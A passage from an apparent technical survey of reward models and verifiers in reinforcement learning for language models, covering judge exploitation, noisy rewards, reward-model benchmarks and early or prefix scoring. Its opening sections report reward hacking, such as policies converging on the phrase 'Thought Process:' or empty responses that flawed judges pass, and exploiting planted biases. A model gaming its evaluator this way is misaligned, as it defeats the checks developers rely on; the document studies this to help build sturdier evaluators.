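Language-model judges have exploitable flaws even when no one adds a keyword rule to them. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

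Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct test results they saw, but a larger share of the smaller judge's passes were wrong. The pattern looks like overoptimization. Plesner and colleagues don't claim more than that, because they had one run per judge and each judge scored a different policy's responses. They didn't identify a particular trick that the second policy had learned.

In other experiments, researchers identified how the policy exploited the judge. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a run by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to pass responses that merely began like an explanation. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment in the survey, five out of ten runs on math problems collapsed against a pass/fail judge, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge passed. It converged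 on empty responses within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge and didn't collapse, so chance plays a part in whether a policy learns to exploit such a flaw.

The researchers in that experiment then trained the judge to reject the strings it had wrongly passed. This prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused across two datasets, and it cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42. Repairing known flaws was therefore enough to protect a run of this length, but a new search still found strings that the improved judge passed between 9% and 31% of the time.

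A judge's type can matter as much as its accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker of math answers with a judge they had trained for the task. The trained judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to exploit it, and its scores diverged from the true results after about 450 steps. The rule-based checker rejected many correct answers but was much harder to exploit. A judge that gave a score directly, without first writing an explanation, also resisted exploitation in their experiment.

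In an experiment with eight planted biases, the policy began exploiting six of them between steps 68 and 478 and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected to the task took longer to find. A short test run may therefore end before the policy has found a flaw that would ruin a longer run.

### Why studies of imperfect checkers disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang) were published in the same year and seem to conflict. Gupta and Joshi argue that most such conflicts can be explained by the kind of error each team studied.

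The optimistic results mostly come from random errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on math. It still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. Zhu and Kang instead replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Such an error rewards the same wrong answer each time the question comes up, and it's an answer the model already tends to give. The cost was 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were supposed to be. (About 16% of these "wrong" answers turned out to be correct.)

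That loss is real but much smaller than the collapse caused by the "python" rule. A wrong reference answer affects the reward for only one question, whereas if the evaluator rewards a particular word or an empty response, the policy can earn that reward on every prompt. In the survey, errors that the policy can exploit across prompts are the ones that reliably lead to plateaus or collapse.

Random errors can also do harm. Mansouri and colleagues found losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points from independent flips. They trained for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty and without PPO-style clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. The fixed length and the penalty can each turn slower learning into a permanent loss. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that with a KL penalty, training settles where the evaluator's influence balances the pull toward the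 starting model, so a noisier evaluator leaves the policy closer to where it began. The effect of random errors also depends on the policy. In Lv and colleagues' set-up, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that whether a policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence fits this well, but the conclusion is easier to apply after a run than before it. They call a false pass exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and in practice researchers often find this out by watching it happen. The controlled studies avoid this circularity because the researchers planted the errors, but nobody has a complete list of triggers to check for a natural judge.

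In many of the optimistic results, some of the apparent tolerance of bad rewards may come from the models and benchmarks used. Random rewards once raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still dispute the cause, but Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Rad and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because their uninformative evaluator produced almost no gain.

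### How far the results carry over to human preferences

In the preference experiments, the "true" reward is the output of another model. This model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas human labelers often disagree, so a reward model trained on its labels has an easier task than one trained on human choices. The evaluator may also share errors with the model that supplies the "true" reward, especially when one has labeled the other's training data. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, which looks like progress in the experiment's results.

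In at least one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy with judges that reason before scoring, and the policy no longer exploited only the training judge. Its responses also fooled the stronger judge that stood in for the true reward, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a public test of creative writing.

The pass/fail experiments avoid this problem where an exact answer exists, but preferences have no exact answer. Youden's index requires a cutoff between good and bad responses, and reasonable people may choose different cutoffs. A tolerance of 20% noise on short Python problems therefore doesn't establish how much disagreement between raters a chat model can tolerate. The contrast between random and triggerable errors is more likely to apply to preference training. A reward model's mistakes depend on features of the response, such as its length or tone,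 and a policy can learn to produce those features just as it learned to write "python".

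## Tests of evaluators on fixed sets of responses

The most direct way to test an evaluator is to train a policy with it, but each test requires a full training run. Developers choosing among dozens of reward models therefore usually compare them on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with labels for which responses are better. Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling well, but the evidence that they predict the results of reinforcement learning is limited and partly contradictory. Researchers can also use fixed responses to test early scoring with little compute, by cutting a response short and comparing the fragment's score with the score or label of the full response.

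### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a reward model scores the one right response to a prompt above three wrong ones. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six categories, and about 70% are questions that people typed to chatbots and that earlier tests had not used.

The researchers obtained wrong responses in different ways. For factuality, they sampled answers from language models, sometimes with an instruction to include subtle errors, and kept a label only if two language-model judges agreed on it. For precise instruction following, they added a constraint to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter u, and used a program to check whether responses followed it. All four responses to each of these prompts come from the same model, so they should be about equally good apart from the constraint.

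The "Ties" category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well here if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The category therefore tests the size of score gaps, which ordinary accuracy does not measure.

Malik and colleagues first checked the benchmark without any training. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring one. The selected responses' average performance on seven sets of tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made little difference. The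 correlation may therefore be lower for the policies that developers most want to improve.

For the second check, Malik and colleagues trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
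| Tulu base, deliberately bad training labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. A reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark produced the best policy, with a gain of 6.6 points. Training a reward model on other prompts also reduced the gain, but by less.

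The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on which reward models one includes. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.72 for all 17. It falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which was trained on reversed preferences and ruined the policy trained with it. For the 14 that scored about 50 or more, it is −0.72, although their benchmark scores still correlate at 0.66 with the best-of-16 results. The negative correlation comes from including mismatched reward models and doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine matched models, the PPO results are too close together to rank.

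Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several PPO settings for each reward model. A careful developer would choose a final model this way, but it can hide reward hacking that starts later in a run.

### Why the base model might matter

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were trained from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch in the experiment arose in post-training.

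Reward models tend to favor text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked responses from language models in the same family somewhat higher than the other families did. The effect held when they separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with responses from only one family would therefore favor some reward models, which is one reason RewardBench 2 includes responses from 20 models.

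This bias does not fully explain the PPO results. The candidates in the best-of-16 test came from the same Tulu model that PPO started with, and the Llama-based reward models chose among them better than any other reward models did. The Llama-based models could evidently judge that model's responses, at least on the test questions.

PPO differs from best-of-N in ways that could explain the gap. It uses the size of score differences as well as their order, and it moves the policy toward new kinds of response. The PPO prompts also differed from the test questions. The effective strength of the KL penalty also depends on the reward model's score range. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that is a small change and doesn't rule out differences in score range as a cause.

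They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, and each prompt has 32 responses from a single model. The second part resembles reinforcement learning in that the reward model has to find the good responses among many from the same model, which made its errors without being asked to make them.

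To check the benchmark, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them all with each reward model. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. They then used DPO to train a policy on each reward model's set of pairs, released the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

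The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the untrained model. Training with five of the reward models raised the score, and training with the other four lowered it slightly. The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so much of the ranking is uncertain.

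Frick and colleagues report that their evaluations achieve a 77% Pearson correlation with these results, which is a coefficient of 0.77 and corresponds to 59% of the variance. With nine policies, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. This interval understates the uncertainty because the researchers compared many metrics and categories on the same nine policies before identifying the best predictors. The top metric in such a comparison will usually do less well on new policies.

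Plain pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the results best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 Arena models in the right order predicted almost nothing. A reward model can learn which language models are generally better without being able to tell a good response from a bad one from the same language model.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Correlations within such a narrow range can easily be low or negative, even for a test that separates good reward models from bad ones.

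Using DPO limits what the check can show about RLHF. Each reward model selected from a fixed batch of 16 responses, much as in best-of-N sampling, and never scored anything the policy wrote later in training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues partly test this, because they include PPE scores for the same reward models. Among the 14 that scored about 50 or more on RewardBench 2, accuracy on PPE's human votes correlates at −0.29 with the PPO results. Changing the benchmark therefore doesn't solve the problem of mismatched reward models.

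### Weak correlations in other studies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, ICLR 2025) found only a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how well accuracy predicted policy quality depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

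*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs of responses in which both are generally good, but only one meets the user's stated needs. Most reward models in the test were given no information about the user, and the best one reached 76% in its strongest category. That score is possible partly because some personal needs, such as advice on talking to a supervisor, overlap with what most people would want.

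Ma and colleagues compared six reward models' accuracy on a benchmark with the quality of the responses obtained by using those models in best-of-16 sampling and PPO. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor because two older personalized benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

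Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the rank correlation for PPO would be 0.90. Ma and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on hundreds of pairs, but these intervals don't address the uncertainty from having only six reward models.

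The PPO runs were also unusual in using a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty. Two of the six trained policies scored lower on average than the untrained model. Another rose from about 0.15 before training to 0.36 on lifestyle questions, but fell from about 0.14 to 0.02 on society and culture. Such erratic results make it hard to separate the effect of the reward model from instability in the training.

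| Check | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 for all; −0.72 for the 14 that scored about 50 or more |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on 16 samples per prompt | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 (ranks) |

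The correlations with trained policies in this table are based on 32 policies that started from just three models. Only 23 of the policies went through reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

### What to measure before training

The results still support using a benchmark to reject bad reward models. The three trained on deliberately bad labels scored lowest on RewardBench 2, and none produced a policy as good as those from the nine matched reward models. Above that level, a few more points of average accuracy are weak evidence that a reward model will train a better policy.

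Accuracy on the policy's own responses is more relevant than accuracy on other models' responses, because the policy's responses are the ones the evaluator will score. Two responses from different language models may differ in obvious ways, such as style or competence, whereas two from the same policy are often much alike. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward models most likely to cause reward hacking were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. To measure accuracy on the policy's responses, a developer can sample several per prompt and get reliable labels for some of the pairs. The developer can also use the same responses to estimate reward variance, and can repeat the test during training to see whether accuracy has fallen as the policy changed.

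Averages over categories can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one evaluator is right 80% of the time in each of five categories, while another is right 90% of the time in four and 40% in the fifth. Both average 80%, but training with the second would tend to make the policy worse in the fifth category. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the Arena results slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any domain, which is plausible, but with nine policies the improvement is too small to count as separate evidence.

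### Scoring part of a response

In theory, an ordinary reward model's prefix scores can be arbitrary. Researchers have reported very different answers about whether they are arbitrary in practice.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each prompt in UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, to score the first 100 tokens of each response and then the whole response. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaSearch, which writes a response in fixed-length blocks and keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each block. The correlation reported for AdaSearch rises from 0.51 to 0.97 over successive blocks.

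Two papers on other methods for guiding generation differ on how well the scores of partial responses match those of full responses. *Cascade Reward Sampling* (2024), by Bolian Li and colleagues, reports a strong correlation, while *TreeBoN* (2024), by Qiu and colleagues, reports almost no correlation. Nikulkov instead measured pairwise accuracy by reading each reward model's output halfway through both responses in a preference pair and checking whether the preferred response scored higher.

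| Source | Evaluator | Prefix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (InCo-DPO) | ArmoRM | First 100 tokens | Correlation of 0.81 |
| Quamar and colleagues (AdaSearch) | Different scorers for different tasks | Successive blocks of fixed length | Correlation of 0.51 rising to 0.97 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | Ordinary reward model | Segments of varying length | Strong correlation |
| TreeBoN | Ordinary reward model | Partial responses | Almost no correlation |
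| Nikulkov | Seven ordinary reward models, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Half of each response | 48.0% to 60.1% pairwise accuracy |
| Nikulkov | The same base models after temporally coherent training | Half of each response | 57.6% to 88.9% pairwise accuracy |

### Why the measurements disagree

The correlation of 0.81 was calculated across responses to different prompts. Some prompts may get high scores for nearly every response, whole or partial, because they are easy or because the reward model tends to give their topic high scores. These differences between prompts would produce a correlation on their own, but they wouldn't help a policy choose between two continuations of the same prompt.

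Suppose differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in both the partial and the full scores, and the two scores have a correlation of only 0.2 within each prompt. The correlation over all responses would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the partial scores would put two responses to the same prompt in the same order as the full scores only 56% of the time. The same evaluator could thus have a correlation above 0.8 and a pairwise accuracy below 60%. If the correlation within each prompt were instead 0.81, the two scores would agree on about 80% of pairs.

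Short responses also inflate the correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some responses have fewer than 100 tokens. For these, the prefix is the whole response, so the two scores are identical. If a fifth of the responses were that short and their scores had the same mean and spread as the rest, the correlation for the longer ones would be about 0.76, or 0.62 if half were that short. Short responses could explain part of the high correlation, but probably not most of it.

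One hundred tokens make up two thirds of a 150-token answer but only a tenth of a 1,000-token one. Nikulkov avoids this variation by always using half of the response. In AdaSearch, the rise from 0.51 to 0.97 is partly a result of the test's design, because the last prefix is the complete response. The figure for the first blocks is more informative, since most of the response is still unwritten at that point.

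How researchers present a prefix to the evaluator may matter as much as the prefix's length. Wang and colleagues scored the first 100 tokens as if they were a whole response. If they used the reward model's normal input format, it would have added an end-of-response marker, where the model was trained to give its score. Nikulkov instead reads the output at a middle token, without that marker. He finds that ordinary reward models' outputs become meaningful only near the end of a response, and that even his own models' scores often jump at the final marker. An ordinary reward model might therefore score a fragment reasonably well as a short response, but give a nearly useless output at the same point in a longer response.

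Cascade Reward Sampling ends its segments where the language model's next-token uncertainty is high. These points often fall at the end of a phrase or thought, so a prefix that stops there looks more like a finished response than a prefix cut off mid-sentence does.

The usefulness of prefix scores also depends on the task. Quamar and colleagues use a small general reward model for harmlessness, a sentiment classifier for film reviews, and a process reward model for math. A refusal or a positive tone is often clear from the first sentence, but an arithmetic error may come at the end. AdaSearch tries more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. On one set of harmlessness prompts, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred its responses to ordinary ones 73% to 80% of the time across eight language models. The range for best-of-30, with the same amount of computation, was 62% to 77%. Random prefix scores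 would be unlikely to produce this advantage, so the scores must contain some useful information for that task.

The correlations also compare a reward model's scores only with each other. If the model overrates confident writing, it may score both a confident opening and the complete response too high, and the correlation will still be high. Nikulkov's test is stricter in this respect because it uses the preference labels.

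No single difference has been shown to cause the conflict. To separate their effects, researchers would have to score the same responses with the same evaluator, with and without an end marker, and compare only responses to the same prompt. Until then, the midpoint accuracies are the better guide for training, because training depends on comparisons within a prompt.

### How far better training helps

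Temporally coherent training, which teaches a reward model to predict its own final score from each prefix of a response, improved accuracy at the midpoint of a response for all seven base models. The gain was small for Qwen3 1.7B, from 52.3% to 57.6%, and large for Llama 3.1 8B, from 51.1% to 84.7%. Accuracy on finished responses changed by less than one percentage point for every model.

A model trained with DPO can also score prefixes. Its implied score for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. This score is a sum over tokens, so it can be computed for any prefix, and TreeBoN uses scores of this kind to guide its search. In Nikulkov's comparison, these scores were 74% to 80% accurate at the midpoint of a response, but 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary reward models on finished responses.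 At the midpoint, they did better than temporally coherent training on the two smallest models and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but worse on the largest.

Midpoint accuracy also depends on the dataset. When Nikulkov trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, temporally coherent training gave a midpoint accuracy of 84.6% on Skywork's preference data, 76.1% on UltraFeedback and 66.1% on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, where accuracy was only 72.5% even on finished responses. When the test data came from a different source than the training data, midpoint accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 71.4%.

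Some of this success may come from recognizing the writer. If a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other, the first halves may reveal which model wrote which, even if they contain nothing that determines the outcome. Two responses from the same policy offer fewer such clues, so midpoint accuracy could be lower on a policy's own samples. Nikulkov's tests use existing preference datasets and don't measure this.

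Nikulkov's prefix scores only approximate the expected final score. Early in a response, they were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, but even a perfect forecaster would show this pattern, because it isn't yet clear which response will turn out better. A clearer sign of error is that high prefix scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores. The prefix scores therefore understate the differences between promising and unpromising openings, and a training algorithm that used them directly would give the early steps too little credit or blame.

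### Forecasting preferences and finding errors

An evaluator that is good at predicting which response people will prefer may not be good at finding the step where a solution goes wrong. In ProcessBench, a test of mathematical reasoning, an evaluator must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the evaluator does well on both flawed and correct solutions. Llama 3.1 8B with temporally coherent training on Skywork's preference data had an average F1 score of 23.7 out of 100, although the same recipe gave about 85% midpoint accuracy on preferences.

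When Nikulkov trained it on mathematical solutions labeled only by their final answers, its score rose to 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best DPO-based evaluator trained on the same kind of data. Both scores may be slightly too high, because he used one of the four datasets in the average to choose the cutoff for calling a step wrong.

Evaluators trained on step labels scored between 26.6 and 78.3. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team reached 73.5, while two Llama-based process reward models scored below 30, well behind the evaluator trained only on final answers. Training on step labels can therefore make evaluators much better at detecting errors, but the quality of the labels and the base model seem to matter at least as much as having step labels.

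## Training experiments that score responses before they are finished

In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models waits for the complete outcome before assigning credit. Experiments that score partial responses use the scores to divide credit within a response, to cut a response short, or to stop training from rewarding a step for its later consequences. When these experiments report better policies, the improvement usually comes from extra information or extra computation. Scoring early mainly saves the computation needed to generate the rest of the response. The main exception is MONA, which works by preventing later rewards from affecting how earlier steps are trained.

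### Human labels for parts of a response

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score per response with several. Annotators read long answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant passages, wrong facts and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and placed its scores where they applied, for example at the end of a sentence for wrong facts. The resulting policy made fewer errors than one trained on overall preferences. But the feedback for the two policies differed in content as well as position, because a preference between two answers doesn't identify which fact was wrong.

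Their second experiment better isolates the effect of scoring each sentence. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity scorer for each. One policy received a single score for the finished text. The other received a score for how much each sentence changed the text's toxicity, and it learned faster. Those changes add up to the score of the whole text, apart from a constant, so both policies had the same target and differed only in how training divided the credit. In both experiments, the policy finished writing before any score affected it.

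In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's best-known work on step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to check 75,000 solutions to math problems one step at a time, up to the first mistake. They trained a process reward model on the resulting 800,000 labels and used it to choose among as many as 1,860 finished solutions per problem. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left training a policy with reinforcement learning to later work.

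They also ran a smaller experiment that helps explain the advantage of step labels. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: a check of the final answer, a large process reward model's verdict on the whole solution, or that large model's verdict on each step. The models trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions, and those trained on answer checks were worst. Part of the advantage therefore came from noticing bad reasoning behind correct answers, and part came from knowing where the mistake was. Every solution was complete before it was labeled, so both gains came from more informative labels rather than earlier scoring.

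A selection test can't show how a policy would respond to training on these scores. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. An extra step can't raise that product, so padding never helps a solution get selected. If training adds the step scores instead, padding can raise the total.

### Credit from models

A model can learn to assign credit to parts of a response without new human labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which trains a second language model on pass/fail results. This model rewards each token with a log-probability ratio, as DPO-trained evaluators do. After every batch, a checker marks the final answers. PRIME uses these marks to update the second model, then combines them with the token rewards to update the policy.

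Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME learned about 2.5 times as fast as training on final results alone and finished with a 6.9% higher reward. The gain seems to come from using extra computation to generalize across responses. Early scoring cannot explain it, because PRIME computes the token rewards after the response is complete, although they depend only on the text so far and a developer could compute them during generation. The gain also cannot come from new labels, because the second model learns only from verdicts that the policy would have received anyway.

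*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single reward model score for a finished response. It replaces each sentence with alternative versions, rescores the whole response each time and estimates how strongly the score depends on that sentence. A bargaining formula turns these estimates into shares that add up to the original score. A small network, trained alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The method cannot run during generation because every measurement requires the complete response.

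Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. GPT-4o-mini preferred the S2T policy to one trained with ordinary RLHF in 53% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 36.5%. With a separate reward model as the judge, the figures were 51.1% and 39.5%. Part of this difference may reflect how far each policy had moved from the starting model. The policies were compared after equal numbers of training steps, and the S2T policy finished with the highest reward but also the largest KL divergence from the starting model.

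The researchers argue that sentences are safer units than tokens because people judge claims rather than isolated words. Their tests support this for stability: training was more prone to instability early on, at high learning rates, when credit was divided only among tokens. The evidence on quality is less clear. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, the full method beat a sentence-only version by 19 points and a token-only version by 7. Under the reward model, the margins were 5 and 9. The token stage therefore appears more important by the first measure, and the sentence stage by the second.

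To save computation, Nikulkov used a single model as both the reward model and PPO's critic. The model had been trained to predict, from each prefix of a response, the score it would give the finished response. In the simplest version, it stayed frozen throughout PPO training. This version needed 27% less peak memory and 19% less time per step than ordinary PPO, and its policy finished with 26% less KL divergence at a comparable reward-model score.

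The strongest evidence that quality stayed the same comes from a different version, whose critic was a small trained adapter on top of the frozen model. A language-model judge preferred that version's policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 34.3%. For the fully frozen version, the evidence is that reward-model scores were similar, but those scores could miss some changes in quality.

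Nikulkov's prefix scores are available as soon as the policy writes each token, but PPO used them only to calculate advantages for complete responses. The savings came from storing and training fewer networks. Starting with a trained critic may also have helped. An ordinary critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the critic trained gave worse results than training both from the start.

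| Method | Could the score exist before the response ends? | How the experiment used it | What it added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained feedback | For the toxicity scorer, yes | Training on finished responses | Added human error labels, or more scores from one scorer |
| Lightman and colleagues | Yes | Selection among finished solutions | Added human step labels |
| PRIME | Yes | Training on finished responses | Added a second model that learns from the checker's verdicts |
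| S2T-RLHF | No | Training on finished responses | Added repeated scoring of altered responses |
| Nikulkov | Yes | Training on finished responses | Removed the separate critic |

Researchers have also trained evaluators on prefixes for uses other than online reinforcement learning. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to give neighboring prefixes similar scores when the next token was highly predictable. With 40,000 training examples, this raised the model's average RewardBench accuracy from 73.0% to 75.8%. The model was then used for best-of-N sampling and DPO. Here, training on prefixes improved the scoring of finished responses, so the evaluator was useful even without scoring unfinished ones.

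Prefix labels are hard to obtain for qualities that no program can check. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a different method for each type of task. To judge whether a math explanation was engaging, it sampled several continuations from each step and labeled the step positive if a language-model judge approved more than half of them. In tutoring conversations, where a continuation would require a student, the judge rated the unfinished conversation directly. For general questions, an ordinary reward model scored the partial answers, although its training doesn't guarantee that such scores are meaningful. Only the first method samples how a response might continue, so the other two depend on the evaluator's prediction.

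### Training on the first 40 turns

Cutting responses short is most useful when they take a long time to generate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating responses took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in a training step. Its own measurements, on workloads with shorter responses, were 49% and 58%. A coding agent may take dozens of turns, each consisting of an action and its result, before tests can show whether its solution works.

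Contextual Early Reward (CER), from Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, stops every training attempt at turn 40. The reward comes from a rubric prepared in advance for that task:

1. The researchers collect finished attempts at the task and run tests to find out which succeeded.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compares the early parts of successful and failed attempts and writes criteria that might distinguish them. The researchers keep revisions that rank the attempts more accurately and adjust the weights of the criteria.
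3. During training, the policy makes a group of new attempts, all of which stop by turn 40.
4. A judge scores each attempt on every criterion, using evidence from the visible turns. The weighted average is the attempt's reward, between 0 and 1.
5. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward to get the advantage. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 of its 10 points for reproducing the bug, 3 for finding the responsible code and 2 for testing an edit. One attempt does the first two, one does only the first, one does the last two and one does nothing useful. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.45 gives advantages of +0.35, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.45. If all four attempts would eventually have failed, a final test would have given them identical scores and therefore no training signal.

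Subtracting the mean cancels any error that the whole group shares, so the reward doesn't have to equal the chance of success. The update matches the one that true success probabilities would give only if the differences between the attempts' rewards are correct in size as well as order.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. They split the issues three ways, each time using 250 for training, 50 for choosing a checkpoint and 200 for the final test. The baseline, TMax, is an existing training recipe that rewards finished attempts based on their test results.

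| Training | Source of reward | Turns that training updated | Test issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.5% |
| TMax | Tests on the finished attempt | All | 49.7% |
| TMax-40 | Tests on the finished attempt | First 40 | 49.8% |
| CER | Rubric scores at turn 40 | First 40 | 51.6% |

CER used 52.7% fewer policy and judge tokens during training. This count excludes preparing the rubrics, which required finished attempts with test results. Each trained policy's average has a margin of error of about one percentage point, which covers only chance variation in the evaluation. Variation between training runs could account for some of CER's 1.9-point lead.

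Training only on early turns doesn't explain CER's lead, because TMax-40 updates the same turns using the final test results and did no better than ordinary TMax. The rubrics may explain the lead because, unlike the tests, they give partial credit and contain GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of earlier successes and failures. Yao and colleagues also suggest that a final result adds noise, because it depends on turns that training didn't update. A run that applied similar rubrics to finished attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

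Preliminary experiments suggest that stopping early isn't enough and that the information in the rubrics also matters. When a weaker model wrote the rubrics without using test results, training worked less well than it did with test-based rewards.

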